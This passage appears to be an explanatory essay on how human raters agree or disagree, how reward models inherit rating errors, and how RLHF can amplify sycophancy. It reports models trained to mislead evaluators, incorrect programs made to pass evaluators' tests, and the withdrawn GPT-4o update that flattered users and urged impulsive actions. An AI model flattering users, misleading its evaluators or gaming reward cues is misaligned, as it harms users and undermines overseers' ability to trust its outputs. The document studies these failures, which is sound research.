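The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items that both raters label the same way. It is misleading when one label is rare. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of images, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

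These two figures imply that annotators labelled only about 5% of the images hateful. Two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on about 91%, and the annotators closed just over half of the gap between that and full agreement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for social media posts. Annotators' raw agreement exceeded 97% for both scams and adult content, but kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content.

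Statistics also differ in whether they count a difference in raters' severity as disagreement. If one rater always scores a point below another, their scores correlate perfectly, but the intraclass correlation (ICC), in the form that two of the clinical studies below use, is lower. This ICC estimates the share of variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between responses. In this example, it would be 0.67 if each rater's scores had a standard deviation of one point.

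### Two studies of clinicians

Two studies from 2026 asked clinicians to judge AI replies about mental health, and they reached very different levels of agreement.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. For all factors together, the ICC was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of the three. Raising the ICC of the average to 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists per reply, or 32 for the boundaries factor alone. Even then, the ratings would only be a reliable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion.

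Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed strongly on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Raters disagreed just as much on replies about hallucinations, at 0.602.

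The clearest dispute is over boundaries. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A averaged 3.8. In interviews, Rater C reported giving high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203. The ICC was slightly positive, so the negative alpha probably reflects the raters' different levels of severity. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but alpha can be negative without any such reversal. If three raters gave every reply a fixed score of their own, say 2, 3 and 4, alpha would be about −0.5. The negative alpha is also weak evidence of which replies Rater C thought better, because Rater C gave almost all of them the same score.

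Jafari and colleagues also describe Rater C as consistently strict, partly because this rater gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, but their rubric defines 5 on both scales as no harm. Unless Rater C used the scales backwards, this rater was strict about disclaimers but judged the replies safer than the other two raters did.

The second study tested VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-simulated users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis resource. Their answers determined a category, from "Best Practice"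 to "High Potential for Harm", on each of five dimensions. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and pairs of clinicians reached the same category 83% of the time.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for varied backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
| Material | 360 single replies on many conditions | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, on suicide risk |
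| Questions | Eight broad factors, five-point scales | 30 items on specific behaviours |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each batch of 30 |
| Main statistic | ICC | Alpha for unordered categories |
| Result | 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.77 |

The choice of statistic explains little of the gap, since Jafari and colleagues also report an overall alpha, which is 0.147. The material may explain more. The VERA-MH conversations ranged widely in quality, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three raters' average scores were all between 3.6 and 4.2, and replies of similar quality are harder to tell apart. Raters also learn more about the user from a conversation than from a single message.

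Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer may have raised agreement, since their clinicians worked under the same guidelines for managing risk. They also don't know whether agreement would be as high without intensive training. Alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, so feedback between batches did not visibly improve agreement, but the feedback may have prevented a decline.

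*VERA-MH* (2026) reports that the form's narrower questions and fixed order of steps helped to raise agreement. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. A proper test would randomly assign clinicians from several employers to one form or the other and have them rate the same replies.

### Same raters, different questions

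Studies that keep the raters and material the same give better evidence of how the question affects agreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed AI models' day-by-day responses to a user whose delusions grew. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.82 on how far the model had recognised the problem, but 0.28 on psychoeducation, or how well it explained the condition to the user.

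Raters also agreed more on specific questions in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), where pairs of patient actors went through the same medical scenarios. The actors in each pair ranked the doctors and AI systems similarly on items written for that scenario, such as whether the right physical examination took place, but agreed poorly on some broad questions, such as whether the explanations were clear.

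Agreement also depends on the subject of the material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for a model trained on their labels. That limit is too low because all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match about 86% of individual labels.

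Many developers ask raters to compare two responses because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 33 graduate students who labelled the same 720 items in both formats. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But of the items raters strongly disagreed on in one format, they also strongly disagreed on only about a quarter in the other.

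Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Many disputes may instead have been random. Only two people labelled each item, and nobody repeated a format, so lapses alone would produce a different set of disputed items each time. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so raters could have applied different standards in both formats.

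Comparisons did help in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave single scores. Comparisons remove differences in severity, which were large here, with the experts' average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. This is a benefit for preference labels, but it leaves the hardest question about safety labels open, because two raters can agree on which reply is worse and still disagree on whether either is acceptable.

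### What a rubric gains and what it leaves untested

A rubric specifies which features raters should look for and how much each one counts. If they follow it, their policies converge and $G$ between them approaches 1. Like any explicit rule, a rubric also tends to raise $R_s$.

In the boundaries dispute, Raters A and C could each find support for their scores in Jafari and colleagues' scale. A 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where needed, while a 2 means "no disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends professional care without a disclaimer, and doesn't overstep, fits neither description. Both raters would probably have given the same answers to two yes-or-no questions. VERA-MH's rubric goes further and classes a missing reminder about AI status as suboptimal, with low potential for harm, so its designers had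 decided how to rate that omission before any clinician rated a conversation.

Written rules can produce high agreement in general safety labelling as well. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators who applied a published safety policy to model responses reached an average kappa of 0.786. Detailed forms take a lot of work, though. The six clinicians who rated conversations for *K-Bench* (2026), another mental health benchmark, filled in 107 boxes per transcript and 51,146 in total.

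Rubrics can also turn a small disagreement into a large one. In VERA-MH, the most severe item determines the rating for the whole dimension, so one different answer can move the rating from one end of the scale to the other. Of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, 27.5% were between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". By contrast, annotators who gave overall harm ratings in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) disagreed mostly over whether an output was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never chose opposite extremes.

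Agreement between raters who use the same rubric does not establish that the rubric is right. Suppose the rubric gives two raters identical policies and an $R_s$ of 0.9 each, so their ratings correlate at 0.81. If the environmental predictability $R_e$ is 0.6 and the rubric's weights match the truth at 0.9, each rater's achievement is 0.49. If the weights match at only 0.3, achievement falls to 0.16, but agreement is still 0.81.

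*RubricBench* (2026) shows that following a poor rubric can lead people to judge badly. When annotators had to use rubrics written by an AI model to choose between two responses, their accuracy dropped to 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the paper's cases, the rubric ranked following the user's instructions above safety, and so favoured a response that broke the rules.

Experts may not agree on what the rubric should contain, either. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers ranked ten AI outputs by each rubric. Across seven experiments, the median agreement between two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 on Kendall's tau, which means the two rubrics put about 69% to 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order. When all raters share one rubric, the data no longer show this disagreement,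 because the view of one rubric's author has replaced the others.

Whether the behaviours listed in VERA-MH predict harm has not been tested. Its designers drew on clinical guidelines, research and public comments, so the list is not arbitrary. But the conversations were simulated, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the results apply to real users and their outcomes. An AI judge using the same form matched the clinicians' majority rating with an alpha of 0.81, but this shows only that the form is easy to apply consistently.

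Testing the rubric itself would require data on outcomes. Suicide is too rare for a small study to measure. However, a service could ask consenting users whether they contacted a crisis line or told someone they trusted, and check which listed behaviours had made that more likely. Clinical consensus is a weak substitute, since Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

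### Error or a difference in values

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments, including stable differences between judges. Doherty and colleagues object that such differences "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion". They regard only inconsistency as plainly a fault.

Their main example is the US agency that enforces safety rules for trucking companies, which found that identical violations could bring different fines depending on the region and the investigator. In 2005, investigators from across the country set fines for the same set of cases, and a team of facilitators calculated each person's rating policy. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and had not known that they weighted factors such as culpability and past conduct differently. After several rounds of discussion and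 field tests, they agreed on one formula, which the agency distributed to all its investigators.

Both readings apply to that case. The investigators' views were legitimate, but the agency could not let a company's fine depend on who inspected it. A developer faces a similar choice if its single model must give disclaimers to every user or to none. If the model can adapt to different users, the developer may be able to keep both standards.

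Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement among their psychiatrists should be kept. They say Rater A put safety first, Rater B considered whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and Rater C focused on cultural context. An average of the three scores matches nobody's clinical judgment. The researchers doubt that more training would help, because it might only make raters conform, and they recommend that raters state their clinical framework before they start.

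The interviews and the large, consistent gaps between raters support this view, but some of the disagreement may still be error. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot measure how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves. The ambiguous scale for boundaries probably also increased disagreement. Rater B pointed out that the right reply depends on who receives it: "But I might imagine a different person than you do." Disagreement that comes from imagining different users is neither error nor a difference in values, and giving raters a short description of the user might remove it.

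Researchers have tried several ways to separate the causes of disagreement in general safety labelling. One is to have annotators review one another's answers, as in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments. Annotators had initially given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They considered most of the remaining disagreements subjective and accepted the other person's reading as valid.

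Another approach is to check whether annotators noticed the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some people labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and most pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. This suggests that they disagreed because they set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, rather than because they read carelessly. But one person's threshold can also change from day to day, so the same annotators would have to label the same posts again to show whether the differences were stable.

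Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, inferred raters' safety policies from their labels alone. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled for safety. They fitted a set of simple rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject", and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

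Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when only the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the policy was unclear. They also found that when a user claimed the Earth is flat and the model kindly changed the subject, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

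Demographic groups are a rough guide to values, however. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) analysed the harm ratings discussed earlier and found that prompt features explained 27% of the variance, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits what traits could explain. Still, a developer who balances a panel by age, gender and politics cannot assume that it represents every view of harm.

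The table sets out what would point to each cause of disagreement.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random lapses | Raters contradict their own earlier labels | More ratings of each item |
| Misunderstood task | Labels depend on something the instructions exclude | Clearer instructions and training |
| Unclear rule | Raters split on a type of case the rule does not cover | A decision on that type of case |
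| Missing facts | Raters agree once they know more about the user | More context on the rating form |
| Different values | Raters keep to different policies and defend them | A choice of standard, or separate labels |

One way to test for different values is to show raters their own inferred policies and ask whether they stand by them. People often describe their policies badly but can recognise them. In an experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe, accounting students evaluated 160 job offers. Eleven of them later tried to pick out their own weights from a table of 40 students' policies, and seven succeeded. A rater who is embarrassed to see that length has dominated their scores has found an error. Rater C would presumably defend the weight on disclaimers, which would suggest a difference in values.

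If raters keep disagreeing about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, at least one of them is wrong. On questions of values, a majority vote hides the minority's position, but developers can keep the separate labels instead. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending the most disputed items to a person for review or having the model respond to them more cautiously. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. Because these rules can only mark a response unsafe, combining them would flag anything that any group's rules treat as harmful, and the model would refuse more often for everyone.

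## What training does with rating errors

In RLHF, a language model learns from the reward model's scores and not directly from raters' labels, so the effect of a rating error depends on how it changes those scores.

### A reward model is a model of its raters

Psychologists were fitting statistical models to human judges decades before RLHF. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) describes regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The resulting equation applies the expert's rules the same way every time. A reward model does the same for raters, predicting their labels from the text of the responses.

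In the linear case, the lens model gives the accuracy of such a model. Its output is the predicted judgment $\hat Y_s$, which has a standard deviation of $R_s$ and is uncorrelated with the criterion's residual, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(Y_e,\hat Y_s)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y_e,\hat Y_s)}{R_s}=\frac{G\,R_e\,R_s}{R_s}=G\,R_e$$

In the earlier worked example, a model of the rater has a validity of 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the rater, because the model does not include the rater's inconsistency.

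A linear model also loses whatever the rater knew beyond the recorded cues, which is the part that $C$ measures. The model is more accurate than the rater only if

$$G\,R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

This rater outperforms the model once $C$ exceeds 0.12. With the average values of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ from Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, $C$ would have to exceed 0.35. A rater with a little private knowledge can therefore outperform their own model on a task with weak cues, but rarely on a task with strong ones.

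Karelaia and Hogarth found that $G\,R_e$ averaged 0.64 across their 259 environments, while achievement averaged 0.55. The model's advantage over the judge was larger when the environment was predictable, the judge was inconsistent, the cues overlapped little and the experimenter supplied the cue values. It was smaller for experts and for judges who had been able to learn the task. Raters of chatbot answers have to find overlapping cues for themselves, so a model of them probably has a smaller advantage than average. These figures come from the cases used to fit the regressions, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a model of a judge can be properly tested only on new cases.

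The early studies found similar, modest gains. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list many of these studies and measure the gain as the model's validity minus the judge's achievement. Robyn Dawes's model of a graduate admissions committee beat the committee by 0.06 at predicting how faculty would later rate 111 students. Lewis Goldberg's models of 43 bank loan officers beat them by 0.03 at predicting bankruptcy. Some models did worse than the people they imitated, including those of polygraph interpreters (−0.06) and of managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (−0.08). Models had a clearer advantage when the criterion was objective.

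Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it even where the criterion is missing or vague. Most developers are in that position. But Camerer claims only that the model will be slightly better than the judge, who may be poor.

### Which errors the reward model copies

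Random lapses mostly cancel out because the reward model fits one set of weights to thousands of labels, but a consistent preference for the wrong cue remains. The earlier rater who overweighted length had an achievement of 0.09 in judging the share of true claims. A model of this rater has a validity of 0.13, whereas the correct weights would give 0.51.

Fitting one reward model to many raters, like averaging their votes, does not remove the biases they share, such as the weight raters give to length in PRISM.

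Training also cannot supply evidence that raters lacked. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which may contain information the raters don't have, but fitting strengthens the use of a fact only if it helps to predict the labels. If raters cannot tell whether a battle took place in 1415 or 1451, their choices do not depend on the date, so training a model to predict those choices does not teach it to penalise the wrong date. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only give stronger evidence that the date does not affect their choices.

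Real reward models are not linear, so they can learn some of what a linear model assigns to $C$, such as a rater's tendency to trust a confident tone only in short answers. The benefit may be small. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a computer to judge applicants by known rules, then analysed its decisions as if a person had made them. Even when the computer multiplied the cues, a linear model's predictions correlated 0.88 with the computer's decisions. A linear model would fail if one cue reversed the meaning of another, but Rorer's group had found few real examples of this in ten years of looking.

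### How much random error a reward model can absorb

In an experiment separate from the one with swapped answers, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, fell much faster. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

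The reward model's formula explains why the margin, or difference in scores, can shrink while accuracy stays the same. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, 68% still favor A ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). The order is the same, so accuracy need not change, but the margin that fits these labels drops from 1.39 to 0.75. A halved margin therefore does not mean that the model makes twice as many mistakes, and a developer who only picks the highest-scoring response can ignore the margin's size.

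Two other results are more worrying. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 11% of the test pairs, which is not apparent from the 0.9-point drop in accuracy. The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random reversals do not favor any length, so the raters cannot have caused the increase. The reward model seems to rely more on surface features as the labels become less informative, and random error in the labels can turn into consistent misweighting in the reward.

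Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu considers errors on close pairs the more realistic danger because people are least sure of their choices there. But a rater who guesses on close pairs gets only about half of them wrong, whereas Wu reversed them all. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect of a bias on close pairs, such as choosing the longer answer whenever two seem equally good, than of the effect of guessing.

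Both reward models were small. Wu notes that commercial ones typically have at least 7 billion parameters and may tolerate more error, as the larger of the two did here.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward has a validity of 0.30 among answers to the same prompt, and reward and quality are jointly normal.

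The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An answer whose reward is $z$ standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of $0.30z$, so the expected gain is

$$0.30 \times 1.77 \approx 0.53$$

standard deviations of true quality. The chosen answer would be better than a random one about 65% of the time. A perfect reward would gain 1.77, and the original rater, with an achievement of 0.24, would gain 0.42 by scoring all 16 answers by hand. Writing 64 answers instead of 16 would raise the reward model's gain only to 0.70.

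This example shows that a weak reward can still be useful. It also shows why developers should not treat a rising reward as evidence of rising quality, since the highest of 64 random numbers tends to exceed the highest of 16.

Wu observed this effect by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selecting among them with each reward model, and scoring the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. A model trained with half the labels reversed selected answers no better than random choice did, yet the scores it gave them rose steadily with $N$. Because the final judge was another reward model, the experiment shows how much random error worsens selection, but not whether the original raters rewarded the right things.

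### When the trained model can produce the cue

The 0.53 applies when the developer picks among answers the language model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, and some cues are much easier to change than others.

Suppose quality depends on substance, with a standardised weight of 0.5. In the reward, substance has a weight of 0.6 and padding, which is unrelated to substance, has a weight of 0.8. These numbers reproduce the earlier example, with $R_e = 0.5$, $G = 0.6$ and a validity of 0.30. Suppose also that shifting a cue by $d$ standard deviations carries a penalty of $c\,d^2/2$, where $c$ is higher for cues that are harder to change. Training that maximises reward minus penalty shifts each cue by its weight in the reward divided by its $c$. The table sets $c$ to 1 for substance and gives all changes in standard deviations.

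| | Substance | Padding | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues equally hard to change | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| Padding five times easier | +0.6 | +4.0 | +3.56 | +0.30 |
| Same, but padding slightly harmful | +0.6 | +4.0 | +3.56 | −0.10 |

In the second row, an analyst who relied on the validity of 0.30 would expect quality to improve by 1.07, more than three times the actual gain. In the third row, each standard deviation of padding lowers quality by 0.1. The validity measured before training would fall only to 0.22, and a developer who used the reward to choose the highest-scoring of 16 existing answers would still improve quality by 0.39. But a model trained to maximise the same reward would produce worse answers.

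Matching can also collapse even if the raters don't change. The earlier rater who looked only at length had a $G$ of 0.8 because longer answers usually had more citations. If training removes that correlation, $G$ falls to zero. $R_e$ is just as vulnerable, because a citation may predict accuracy only until a model learns to attach one to every answer.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This limits how much the model changes, but relying on the wrong cue may still be the way to raise the reward with the least change.

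### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common if, among the original model's answers, it is positively correlated with a rising function of the reward. For best-of-N selection, the change in how often the behaviour occurs is exactly

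$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $g$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, and $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one.

For example, suppose 20% of answers agree with the false belief, and an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one 60% of the time. If the model writes two answers, both agree in 4% of cases and exactly one agrees in 32%, so the higher-scoring answer agrees $0.04 + 0.32\times0.6$, or about 23%, of the time. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the highest-scoring answer agrees about 31% of the time with 16 answers and 36% with 64. Selection would hardly change a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, because there would be few agreeing answers to select.

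Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to the raters. When the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, it favours agreement on average if the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one average above zero. A majority preference for agreement is not enough, because a few blatant falsehoods that raters firmly reject can offset many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

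To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting from more candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

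The researchers also propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop it from increasing. They have not tested this remedy, and it requires a reliable detector of such agreement during training. A model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. If so, votes on LMArena and thumbs-up ratings in chat products should favour agreement more than ratings from independent annotators do.

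### Does training make people worse judges?

Training might also make the raters less accurate, if wrong answers acquire the features that people trust. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

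For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
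|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent about as long on these outputs as on the others, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

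In the programming results, passing a few simple tests became a less valid cue that a program worked. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, and they were also harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The language model was given only the opening, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. As a result, it could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not reflect whether its answers were correct.

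Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time they gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they truncated the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the prompts, a problem they consider less serious.

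A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source.

If the reply is right, the reward model in the original experiment had an $R_e$ near zero, so training could reward only persuasion. In the rerun, the evidence was available, and training on ordinary preference votes made the model more accurate. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does in general, but they are still a reason for caution on tasks where nobody checks the evidence. The programming result is the stronger of the two, although it comes from only 10 evaluators.

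*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

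OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

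As with LMArena's votes against refusals, the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked. The error was treating them as a measure of whether the response was good for the user. A model can also easily agree with the user more often, so even a small weight on agreement can have a large effect.

OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the reward. In a small user trial, the company got favourable results on thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage. This was a version of the practice that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous in 2019, evaluating a model with the same kind of judgment that trained it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

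Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They knew the company's rules for model behaviour, so they judged the model by a different standard than the trial users did. OpenAI released the update anyway because those users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision, and committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

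## How to find the rating tasks that fail

To catch a mistake like the one in OpenAI's reward before it affects a model, a developer has to test the rating task against something other than more ratings of the same kind. The test below estimates each term of the lens model for one task.

### The test in seven steps

| Step | What goes in | What number comes out | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
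| 1. State the criterion | One written sentence and about 20 borderline cases | How often the sentence's own authors agree on those cases | The question has no settled meaning |
| 2. Draw representative items | A random sample of the responses raters label | Average and spread of each cue, in the sample and in live work | The test is easier than the job |
| 3. Obtain gold answers for a subset | Evidence and time that raters lack | Achievement ($r_a$), or rates of misses and false alarms | The labels are inaccurate, for whatever reason |
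| 4. Insert blind repeats | Some of the same items, days later | Retest reliability | Raters waver |
| 5. Have several raters overlap | Items that several people rate independently | Inter-rater agreement | Raters follow different policies |
| 6. Fit both sides of the lens | Cues, gold answers and ratings | $R_e$, $R_s$, $G$ and $C$ on held-out items | The cues are weak, or raters misweight them |
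| 7. Test again after training | New outputs, new gold answers | The change in every number above | Training has spoiled a cue |

Step 1 comes first because later steps can't fix a mistake in it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so repeating items won't reveal that they disagree about the meaning. Asking a few raters what they think the question means is a better check. If the raters themselves are the authority, the developer skips the gold answers and the left side of the lens.

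When harm is rare, random sampling finds too few harmful responses. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 400 contains about 8 of them. To show with 95% confidence that raters miss fewer than 1% of harmful responses, a developer needs about 300 harmful items with no misses. The developer can sample suspicious responses more heavily and give them less weight in the analysis. But part of the sample should remain purely random, because harmful responses that look innocent will not be among the suspicious ones.

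Gold answers need checking too. Outside raters found defects in 61–64% of the reference answers in an early version of *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records. A rater who disagreed with those answers might well have been right. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two people labelled the same items independently, and a third settled the disputes. The study's headline figure moved from 0.950 to 0.975 and then to 0.900 as the researchers improved the gold labels. The annotators' kappa was 0.967 on the 62 items where both had read identical text, but 0.736 on all 97 items that both had labelled. A developer should therefore check that all raters see the same thing on the screen before looking for subtler causes of disagreement.

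The people who write gold answers should work without AI suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which people who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. Scoring models against these labels raised their F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

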